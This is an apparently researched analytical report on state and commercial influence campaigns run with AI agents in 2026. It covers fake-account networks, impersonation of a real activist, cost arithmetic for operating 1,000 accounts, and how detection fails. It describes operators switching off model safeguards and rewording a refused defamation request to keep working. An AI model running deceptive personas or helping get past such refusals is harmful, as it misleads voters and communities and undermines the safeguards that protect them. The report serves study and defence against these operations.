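*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 18 September 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built AI agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, then filled them with false posts about politics and current events. American officials said this was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating a fake account.

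The officials spoke anonymously because they weren't authorised to discuss the subject publicly, so outsiders can't judge how they knew that agents, rather than people, had opened the accounts. Other articles, such as The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), summarise the Times' report without independently confirming its findings. But the officials also called the campaigns crude, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were trying to exaggerate the threat.

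*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer reprinted version of the article, attributes the Iranian and Chinese campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. Much more is public about the Iranian campaign than about the Chinese one. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians.

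Three weeks before the Times article, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) described what is almost certainly the same network. The two descriptions differ on the role of AI.

| | Frenkel and colleagues | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Networks on several platforms | 4 on Facebook and 31 on Instagram |
| Personas | Everyday Americans in major cities | Activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Atlanta and San Diego |
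| Who ran the accounts | AI agents | "Operators" with links to Iran |
| Use of AI | Every stage of the campaign | Some of the content |
| Followers | Nearly 80,000 | About 79,400 accounts |

Meta did not mention agents when it described this network, and elsewhere in the report it wrote that it had not yet seen hostile groups use them "extensively at scale". Two or three people could run 35 accounts by hand. But Meta mainly sees what happens on its own platforms, and American intelligence agencies may have had evidence from the operators' own systems. The Iranian group may well have used agents for part of the work. However, people could have made the memes that attracted the followers, so the figure of 80,000 is poor evidence of what agents can achieve by themselves.

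Meta used the phrase "technically significant development" for several networks that were experimenting with automation, and its example was a commercial operation in Israel. The Times also quoted the phrase, which could give the impression that Meta had confirmed the Iranian use of agents. Every network in Meta's report used generative AI, if only for a profile photograph, so the presence of AI does little to identify who was running the accounts.

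A Meta spokesperson said the Iranian network had "moderate" reach and "meaningful but limited" engagement, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). Most state-backed campaigns do worse. The operators also sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets proposing to make content together, but none accepted.

Most of this campaign was closer to broadcasting than to infiltration, because following a meme account takes very little trust in the person behind it. The private messages, which required more trust, failed.

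Agent-run networks also seem to have been uncommon on X. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports that posts from inauthentic Russian and Chinese accounts there fell by half during 2024–2026. The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and the company, which sells monitoring of such accounts, concluded that the operators were not widely using agents to create new ones. Its data cover only accounts it recognised as false, so it could have missed agents that imitated people well.

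### IntelEye

One of the two Israeli companies in the Times article was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. No public evidence shows that a government or any other client paid for its accounts.

An American security official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts replied to posts about Israel's upcoming elections and published content both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. But Maor Sellek, a co-founder of IntelEye, said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents, and that only about 1,000 worked, The Jerusalem Post reported. The agents, which used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, left comments to boost engagement and had little success.

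If Sellek is right, IntelEye's agents did not handle every stage of the campaign, because other people had already opened the accounts. Nine in ten of the purchased accounts were unusable.

Sellek said that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and that this was defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posting on both sides of an election fits a test with no political aim, but also a demonstration for future customers, who might be on either side. The research explanation would be more convincing if IntelEye had warned the platforms in advance or published its results, but Sellek claims neither in the quoted statements.

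Even sincere research of this kind has the same ethical problem as the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit. IntelEye's agents joined real voters' discussions before an election without the voters' consent, using about 30 times as many working accounts as the Zurich team.

### The United Arab Emirates and the borrowed witnesses

The operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates had about 300 accounts, but its most ambitious part relied on real people. One operator had Claude play a character called "Deadshot" on a private platform. A standing file gave Claude the same mission in hundreds of sessions, to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The UAE treats the Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, as a terrorist organisation.

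The operator paid for the network of accounts. On 4 June 2026, some of the accounts posted nearly identical graphics that blamed the Sudanese branch of the Brotherhood for instability in the region. Internal reports called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". Claude's documented work was planning, research and writing, and Anthropic did not report that an agent ran the accounts.

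The operator also copied the identity of a real human rights organisation and used it to publish reports written for the UAE. Anthropic calls the organisation Swiss in one place and Sudanese in another, without explaining the difference. Claude then wrote complete speeches for two named people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, where they would appear to be independent witnesses to the war in Sudan. The operator kept any mention of the UAE out of both speeches. Other files contained profiles of 18 members of the European Parliament and material against UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

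Anthropic is inconsistent about whether anyone gave the speeches. Its summary of trends says that someone delivered ghost-written testimony at a live session of the council, but its case study says Anthropic can't confirm that any testimony reached its audience. The case study is safer to rely on because it discusses the evidence for this operation in detail.

A speaker with a real name and passport would be much harder to expose than a sockpuppet, because diplomats who checked the speaker's background would find a real person and might find no sign of who wrote the speech. If the deception were discovered, it would also harm genuine Sudanese witnesses, since the governments they accused could more easily dismiss them as paid mouthpieces.

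### Accounts in preparation at S2T

The fake accounts were a sideline for S2T, the surveillance vendor whose brochure offered to infiltrate private groups. The operator Anthropic connected to the company and banned in June 2026 was mainly building software to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Claude read the users' posts in batches of about 25 and sorted them into six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. It recorded the users' locations and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each finding. It also wrote briefings in the style of an Arabic-speaking government, with suggested counter-arguments.

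A customer could use the profiles to identify members of the diaspora who opposed the Iranian government, then approach them through fake accounts that appeared to share their background and views. Anthropic thought the operator was building up accounts to use later in this way.

But the project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the accounts against real targets. Anthropic describes some of the account names as part of a synthetic dataset for training the software, so some of the 255 accounts may have been test data that nobody meant to put online. The likely customers were in the Gulf, but Anthropic did not identify any.

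### The platform aimed at Malaysian voters

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company behind the roughly 1,000 accounts aimed at Malaysia, was much closer to having a finished product. Its documentation advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but the company presented the platform to outsiders as a defence against disinformation.

According to Anthropic, the operator used Claude to combine census data, election results and millions of voter records into profiles of all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The profiles focused on race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. The platform also ran a news site, Malaysia Pulse, which used AI to rewrite genuine Malaysian reporting and published the results under invented bylines. The site also carried articles from Russian and Chinese state media with the source removed.

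The operator also produced dossiers containing invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused to continue. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same result, much like the Chinese user who rephrased a request for a report on suppressing unrest.

The platform's dashboard let a user choose how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. A company might do this to impress a politician it hoped to sign up, so the request does not show that the prime minister or his staff had asked for the views. The operator pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that it won one. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of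 the Breakout Scale because the content had not spread to real communities.

### An agent that took over a friendship

The UAE, S2T and Malaysian operations all prepared accounts or texts for audiences they did not yet have, whereas the people whom Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin (MEK), the Iranian exile movement, took over an existing audience. They are not a state, but a state could use the same method.

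At least four of them worked for official media outlets of the movement's political wing. They used a shared agent platform called Viktor, which kept long-term files of instructions, banned words and approved sources so the agent could keep working without someone directing each session. They had the agent study the real activist's Telegram posts, then told it in Persian that it was now that person. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts who then discussed politics with the account did not realise that an AI was involved.

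The operators also collected material from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. Anthropic thinks the movement probably directed the work centrally, but could not verify how much control it had.

This is closer to infiltration than mass posting is, because the agent took part in relationships. A bot on X posts to strangers and learns little about those who notice. The activist's contacts answered questions as they would for someone they knew, and the agent had this trust without the months an invented persona would need to earn it.

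If Iranian security officers obtained the dossiers that the operators compiled from these conversations, they could use them to decide whom to question and what to ask.

Impersonating a real activist risks exposure, because the activist can phone a friend, or a friend can mention a conversation the activist never had. An invented persona does not carry this risk, so an intelligence service that wanted to stay in a group for years might prefer one. A cloned account suits an operation that needs trust immediately but does not need to keep it.

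### What contractors change

Hiring a private firm makes it harder to prove who was behind an operation. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Many of the articles supported the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo in its conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic could not confirm who paid for them and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

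The commercial network in Israel that Meta used as its example of automation raises the same problem. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts, and judged that the operators probably worked for several clients, but named none. It also removed pages with about 184,200 followers that were run from France and Spain and promoted Russian military cooperation in Africa's Sahel region. Meta thinks the freelancers behind these pages were probably working for Russians who wanted to hide their involvement.

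Investigators who expose a contractor may therefore have no case against the client. Exposing a firm also does not show that a government hired it, because a political party, a mining company or a rich individual can buy the same service.

Contractors do create some evidence that a state body might not, such as S2T's brochure, because they have to advertise.

A firm can sell the same system to clients with conflicting aims. LKM rewrote the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The Israeli network published anti-Muslim content in France, Britain and Australia, anti-government messages in Iran and Angola, and party politics in Togo and Gabon. In each campaign, clusters of automated accounts posted AI-written comments under the posts of a few main accounts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". The Kenyan operator who ordered political posts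 in batches of 50 also used the template to advertise shops.

Resale spreads the cost of building the system, so a client too small to develop its own can rent one. Other suppliers specialise in accounts. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stored until they were old enough to be useful. It found them while investigating fraud and did not connect them to any influence operation, but IntelEye's purchase shows that firms working on politics also use this market.

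The client also has to rely on the seller to find out whether the operation worked. BBS Bilisim's dashboard recorded millions of views for a senior Malaysian official's account, but the company's software could generate views, so a customer who ordered a million could receive them without any voter seeing the post. An official who commissioned the work may not object, because an impressive total is useful in a report to superiors.

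Some clients try to measure opinion directly. ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, worked with a Russian public relations firm to promote Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, to Americans. At the same time, the campaign surveyed Americans about whether they viewed Dmitriev positively. Surveys are a better test than view counts, but Meta found that the campaign's surveys often used emotional, leading questions, which would tend to produce the answers the client wanted.

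A company that has been caught has the opposite incentive, to play down its results. Sellek was defending IntelEye against an accusation of manipulating an election debate when he said that its agents had little success, and a salesperson might have described the same thousand accounts as more effective.

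## How far AI changes scale and effect

The table compares the main operations, using figures from platforms, investigators and researchers where they exist. In the automation column, low means AI drafts text, middle means it holds conversations and high means it runs the accounts.

| Operation and sponsor | Purpose | Accounts | People needed | Automation | Measured reach or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
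| Scottish independence network, probably Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Change opinion | More than 80 | Unknown | None known in the writing | Nearly 250,000 followers, over a million reposts |
| "Unheard Voice" accounts, people associated with the US military | Change opinion | 146 on Twitter, plus Facebook and Instagram accounts | Unknown | None known in the writing | 0.49 likes per tweet |
| Campaign against Chinese vaccines, US military | Change opinion | At least 300 in the Philippines | Unknown | None known | Tens of thousands of followers |
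| Virtual agents, Berlin's intelligence office | Collect intelligence | 413 | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| Overwatch, Pinal County, Arizona | Find suspects | Up to 50 personas | Unknown | Middle or high, according to the seller | No arrests after six months |
| r/changemyview experiment, University of Zurich (not a state) | Test persuasion | 34 | Unknown | Model wrote, researchers checked | 137 deltas from 1,783 comments |
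| Cyber special operations, linked to Chinese law enforcement | Silence critics, change opinion | Thousands | 300 in one province, total unknown | Low | Under 0.3% of posts drew more than 300 shares or comments |
| Search for informants in Syria, aligned with China | Recruit informants | Unknown | At least one | Between low and middle | No known recruits |
| Meliorator, affiliates of RT | Change opinion | At least 968 | Unknown | Software created and ran accounts | Unknown |
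| Network posing as Americans, Iran | Change opinion | 35 | Unknown | Disputed | About 79,400 followers |
| IntelEye, no known client | Research, according to the company | About 1,000 working | Unknown | High | Little success, according to the company |
| Impersonation of an activist, linked to the People's Mojahedin (not a state) | Collect intelligence | Unknown | At least four | Middle | Dossiers on dozens of people |

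The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to its reach. The Scottish network's handmade accounts averaged about 3,000 followers each, while the Iranian accounts of 2026, which used at least some AI, averaged about 2,300. IntelEye had far more working accounts than either network and apparently achieved less.

These cases also can't show how much labour AI saves, because the number of people involved is unknown for nearly all of them. The only large figure, 300 operators in one Chinese province, comes from an operation that was already using AI.

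### The cost of 1,000 accounts

A worked example gives a rough idea of the saving. Suppose 1,000 accounts each write 20 replies a day, or 20,000 in total, under these assumptions:

- A person takes three minutes to read a post and answer it, and costs $10 an hour.
- For each reply, a model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and the model has to read its instructions, the discussion and the persona's history.
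- The model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. These are round figures for a small commercial model, and the largest models cost several times more.
- A person who checks a finished reply takes 15 seconds.

| Method | Staff time per day | Wages per day | Model fees per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write every reply | 1,000 hours | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
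| The model writes and people check every reply | 83 hours | $833 | $50 | $883 |
| The model writes and people check one reply in 100 | 50 minutes | $8 | $50 | $58 |

Writing everything by hand would take about 175 full-time staff, while checking all of a model's output would take about 15. The model's price hardly matters, because even if it were ten times higher, the fees would be only 5% of the wage bill for writing by hand. Once a model does the writing, the operator mainly has to decide how much of the output to leave unchecked.

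The example leaves out the cost of managers, equipment and accounts. If only a tenth of purchased accounts worked, as at IntelEye, an operator would have to buy 10,000 to get 1,000 that worked. If each cost $1, which is another assumption, the 10,000 accounts would cost as much as 200 days of model fees. If platforms removed the whole network every month, replacing it would cost more than six times as much as that month's model fees.

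According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known human operation, had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height in 2016, across 470 pages, accounts and groups. That is only two or three pieces per person a week, so either the count leaves out many short posts or most of the work was something other than writing. Either way, it would be wrong to assume that a model could replace all 400 people.

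### What stays scarce

Because AI makes text easier to produce, working accounts become relatively more valuable. An operator can replace posts in minutes, but not an account's age, followers or reputation. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi lost almost 200 accounts within days.

When OpenAI published its first cases, the company's Ben Nimmo similarly told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps with volume and translation but does not solve the main problem of getting content in front of people in a credible way. Two years later, the Chinese operators who invented Americans angry about data centres still had that problem. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that they also had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, but OpenAI still found no meaningful spread beyond their own activity.

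Gaining people's trust is harder than creating a plausible profile, which is why the Iranian network's private proposals failed while the people who impersonated an activist got answers immediately.

AI has made local knowledge easier to obtain, but it is still limited. A model that writes idiomatic Arabic probably still lacks information about moderators' personal disputes or what a closed group discussed last week, unless someone has already gained access and collected the messages.

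People also have to direct the operation by choosing the target and deciding what would count as success. Part of this work can be automated too. The operators of a Russian propaganda site decided its purpose themselves, but they had a model score news articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to republish.

### Exposure to Russian accounts in 2016

An operation's reach is how many people see or respond to it, and its effect is how it changes what they think or do. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured both for the 2016 US election in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They linked survey answers from 1,496 US Twitter users to the posts in those users' feeds. The users gave their views in April 2016 and again just before the election, and the polling company YouGov later recorded how they had voted.

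The researchers estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts. But 1% of the users in the study received 70% of the exposures, and 10% received 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already leaned towards Donald Trump.

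In the last month of the campaign, users' feeds also contained far more posts from national news media (an average of 106 a day) and politicians (35) than from Russian accounts (four). The median user saw no Russian posts in a given week.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's policy views, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. For 17 of the 18 outcomes concerning policy views and polarisation, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. Exposure was associated with an estimated fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote (90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78).

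This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a tiny one. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, which is just inside that interval, although Hillary Clinton would have needed other states as well to win. The study was observational, and 1% of its sample is only about 15 people, so a few heavy users strongly influence the estimates. It covers only Twitter and does not measure the effects of the emails Russia hacked and leaked.

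### A propaganda site that adopted AI

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied how a real operation changed when it started using a language model. DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian operation that spread invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets and changed little more than the name of the source. Around 20 September, it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. The researchers could date the change because the site accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that named the model.

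A study of a website that adopted AI draws on 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. It also covered a wider range of topics, since AI let it give mainstream reporting the slant it wanted instead of relying on outlets that were already slanted.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch, using ten from each period. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

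Before it began using AI, DC Weekly copied its articles rather than writing them, so the figure of 2.4 does not show how much faster a model is than a writer. The operators may also have changed their staffing or aims at the same time. The survey measured how people responded to articles the researchers gave them, not how many Americans chose to read DC Weekly or whether it changed their minds.

Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one of the site's stories, which falsely claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who worked on the DC Weekly study, have since measured how far such stories entered public discussion. They explained the research to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

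Linvill, Warren and their colleagues tracked 11 false stories about Zelenskyy's spending that came from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. Each story contained a word that almost nobody had used about him before, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts that contained both his name and that word. In the week after it appeared, a story accounted on average for about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X.

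That is a large share, although such a count includes posts that mock or debunk the story. The 11 stories were also well documented, so they may have been more successful than most. Linvill argued that such a campaign can work without changing anyone's beliefs, because politicians may mistake what people talk about for what they think. A study of voters' attitudes would not detect this effect. But the campaign spread the stories mainly through influencers whose followers wanted to believe them, and using a model to write faster does not give a campaign such influencers.

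### Elaborate fronts

Two Russian operations that used ChatGPT in 2026 put much of their effort into building institutions that looked real. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Its website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Of 36 sampled articles linked to its experts, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it credited to the wrong people.

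The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that promoted the website's articles, which it did not write. Most of these posts got few views. The operation's Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, found the operation's infrastructure more notable than its reach. In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, she reports that the site listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it. The operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic sites. A reader checking a suspicious claim might find such a paper and take it as confirmation.

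The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) went further. One was the Russian operation with the sham research centre in Latin America, which OpenAI called Dark Clark after the centre's invented leader, Mia Clark. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reports that OpenAI put it in Category Five. None of the first five operations OpenAI disclosed had rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

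During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, Dark Clark released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Officials deny rumours they think people might believe, so the denial is good evidence that the recording spread, but not that it changed what anyone did.

The other operation, which OpenAI linked to Iran, used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI put it in Category Four. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, Antoniuk reports, but the operation's own social media comments got little response. The personas needed to convince only a few editors to reach audiences that the operators could not have built themselves.

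These ratings suggest that not every AI-assisted operation fails, but they are weaker evidence that AI caused the success. The research centre's unwitting local staff produced much of its material. ChatGPT helped with fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, but OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

### Swarms and manufactured consensus

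Schroeder and colleagues think operations like the one in 2016 are a poor guide to the future, because human labour, blunt messages and slow revision limited them. A swarm of AI agents could coordinate without constant orders, map a community's relationships and enter it, vary its writing enough between accounts to escape detection, test messages continually, and stay active around the clock.

One danger is manufactured consensus. People judge what is true or acceptable partly by how many others seem to agree. When 50 members of a forum reach the same view separately, their agreement is some evidence for it, but 50 accounts controlled by one operator are a single source, and the other members have no way of knowing this. Repetition may add to the effect, because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. CopyPasta campaigns repeat the same text from many accounts,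 and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines how AI could reword each copy.

The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that field experiments have found "modest, if any, attitude shifts" from online manipulation. They expect people to respond to what their peers seem to think rather than to evidence. In the one-to-one experiments, however, models persuaded people mainly with facts and claims that sounded factual. Both could be true if people accept an argument in private but follow the majority in public.

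Constant testing helps a swarm of AI personas only if its operators can measure what they want to change. They can easily count likes and replies, but private changes of opinion are harder to measure. A swarm that learned from likes might become popular by telling people what they already believed, as the Russian accounts mostly did in 2016.

DiResta judged in October 2026 that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of influence campaigns, though she leaves open whether such campaigns change public opinion. In her examples, Iranian state propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their campaigns and help plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles. The DC Weekly study supports her judgement more firmly for quantity than for quality, since the rewritten articles were no more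 persuasive than the copied ones.

### Small communities

Most studies of the effect of false accounts concern national elections, where the accounts compete with thousands of politicians and news outlets. If 20 personas joined a forum with 60 active members, they would make up 25% of its active membership. Under the assumptions in the cost example, their 400 replies a day would cost about $1 in model fees. At 20 personas per forum, 1,000 accounts could cover 50 forums.

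In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues describe an experiment with ten online groups. People met in changing pairs and earned money when they both gave the same name to a person in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced participants who always used a different one. The rest of the group switched to the new name if these participants made up about 25% of the group or more, and otherwise kept the old one.

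This naming game is weak evidence about politics. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another and were paid to agree, so they lost nothing by switching once enough others had. Someone who opposes immigration or supports Scottish independence has reasons for that view, and often friends who share it. Members of a forum can also ignore newcomers, argue with them, ask a moderator to remove them or leave. If twenty strangers joined a group of 60 in the same month, members would probably become suspicious before they began to agree with them.

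The experiment is more relevant to a group's habits than to its members' beliefs. These habits include which insults people tolerate, which sources they link to and whether they answer doubters or abuse them. They are partly conventions, which members follow because others do. Personas could plausibly change these habits without persuading anyone about the underlying issue.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar game with groups of language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. The models settled on shared names without central direction, and a committed minority could overturn that choice. The minority needed for this varied widely in size, depending on the model and the name already in use, so the 25% threshold is not fixed even in such a simple game. Andrea Baronchelli also worked on the 2018 experiment and on the swarm paper by Schroeder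 and colleagues, which cites this kind of tipping point as a risk.

A group made up entirely of models can't show how people would respond to personas in their community. Models have no friends in the group and no stake in its cause, and they don't leave when the tone changes. People do leave, and in a small forum this may be the personas' most likely effect. If 20 personas made the discussion so hostile that half of the 60 real members left, the personas would make up 40% of the remaining voices without having changed anyone's mind. An operator who wanted to break up the group would have succeeded.

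## How the operations were found, and whether AI personas can be detected

The members of a small forum could remove 20 personas if they knew which accounts were fake. But in the operations described so far, the personas' writing alone was seldom enough to expose them. The table groups the main cases by how they were found.

| What exposed the operation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Leaks and insiders | GCHQ's training slides, HBGary Federal's emails, the GoLaxy documents, former officials' accounts of the campaign against Chinese vaccines, the officer who described Germany's virtual agents to a journalist |
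| Procurement papers and other public records | Centcom's persona-management software, Joint Special Operations Command's request for invented internet users, Pinal County's contract for Overwatch |
| Platform signals | The "Unheard Voice" accounts, the Iranian network posing as Americans, the commercial network in Israel |
| AI companies' logs | The cyber special operations linked to Chinese law enforcement, the search for informants in Syria, the Emirati, Malaysian and People's Mojahedin operations |
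| Operators' mistakes | The Scottish independence network's borrowed slogan, the model's notes that DC Weekly published by accident |
| The researchers' own disclosure | The University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview |

As far as the published evidence shows, wording alone exposed none of these operations. The Scottish network came closest, but the researchers needed dates, hashtags and links between websites as well as the odd slogan. DC Weekly's stray notes proved that a model had rewritten its articles, but not who owned the site. Platforms publish little of their evidence, so wording may have mattered more in their takedowns than outsiders can tell.

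AI companies can read the prompts, but they sometimes still rely on outside tips. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations it described this way. One was the Kenyan operation, which OpenAI reported after noticing activity on its own platform. The other was a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui who used Claude to produce material for a Central African radio station, and whom the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner had identified. Operators also reveal themselves, as the Iranian propagandists did when they repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles after taking care to hide where they were.

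### Layers of detection

Investigators can examine a persona's wording, the behaviour of its account, its links to other accounts, the technical traces it leaves and its operator's use of a language model.

AI has weakened wording more than any other kind of evidence. Investigators used to connect fake accounts through clumsy translations and copied text, both of which a model can easily avoid. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts, with no identified sponsor, that mostly praised officials in the second Trump administration. A model varied each reply slightly, which made the replies harder for Alethea's software to match.

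The accounts' behaviour was more revealing. The operators had created most of them in batches on the same dates, and some shared a profile picture. The accounts posted mainly on weekdays, during American working hours. AI makes behavioural evidence less reliable too, because an agent can give each account a plausible routine, but this evidence was becoming less reliable before language models. By 2017, detectors already did much worse on bots designed to look human, according to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026).

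Links between accounts include one account reposting another, or several making the same claim at about the same time. Accounts with a common purpose still have to make related claims, even if they word them differently. On 11 September 2025, several of the fake news sites that Anthropic traced to the French agency LKM published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

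AI leaves most technical traces intact, because accounts still need devices, internet connections and payments. About 70 of LKM's sites looked independent but ran on the same hosting setup, which connected them to one operator. Usually only a platform or hosting company can see such evidence. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) points out that platforms have also made it harder for outsiders to get data on anything except content. Independent researchers therefore depend increasingly on wording, the kind of evidence that AI has weakened most.

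If the operator uses a commercial model, the developer's logs add a further layer.

### The Grinch in Lima

Personas can write fluently and still fail because they misunderstand the conversation. Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes more than 500 Telegram accounts that posed as ordinary people, such as Americans living near the southern border, and promoted pro-Russian views. A language model probably wrote their comments.

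On 12 December 2024, a channel about Latin American migration to the United States reposted a Peruvian police video of an officer dressed as the Grinch breaking into a drug den in Lima with a sledgehammer. Within minutes the network posted 28 indignant replies. They treated the stunt as evidence that the US government had the wrong priorities, and some complained about Ukraine. The same accounts left 45 comments about the Israel–Hamas war and American immigration policy under a skincare advertisement.

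The instructions seem to have specified grievances to raise, with no check on whether they fitted the post. Some profiles displayed the prompt used to generate replies. Members complained about bots, and administrators deleted posts and banned accounts. This limited the network but didn't stop it, and it was still active a year later. The bots were also easy to spot, because 28 angry replies to a joke are conspicuous. A single persona that usually stayed quiet and replied sensibly would have been less noticeable.

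### Whether people can tell

In a 2025 Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time, knew that one of them was an AI, and had five minutes to decide which. These conditions gave judges a better chance of spotting the AI than most forum members have. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers gave it a character to play. Without the character, they picked it 36% of the time. In a later 15-minute test, judges picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

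Students did slightly better than judges recruited online, perhaps because they could ask about life on campus. A group whose members know one another offline may have a similar advantage. Members of an open forum share much less private knowledge that they could test newcomers on.

People do no better in groups, according to *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The study put 786 people into three-member teams, some of which included undisclosed AI agents. Afterwards, participants labelled 32% of their AI teammates and 28% of their human teammates as AI, which is statistically no better than chance. People who knew more about AI did not do reliably better. Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly or seemed scripted, but these impressions had little to do with who was an AI.

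Other experiments give slightly more encouraging results. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 203 participants identified human discussions 61% of the time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes and guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. In the paper's own small test, 17 people and 19 models chatted in groups of four, and only half of the participants whom people identified as human were human.

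Jones advises people to be much less confident that a stranger online is human, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. That is sensible before sharing a secret, but suspicion alone does not make anyone better at detecting AI. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), 221 students took part in online discussions for four days. In discussions with no AI, 61% suspected that one was present, compared with at most 66% in discussions that included AI.

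The students also had a reason to welcome the AI participants. In human-only discussions, 63% of participants received no reply, compared with 21% to 27% when AI agents were present. A persona could therefore become liked by replying to people everyone else ignores, and members may not want to look closely at someone who does that.

### Automatic detection

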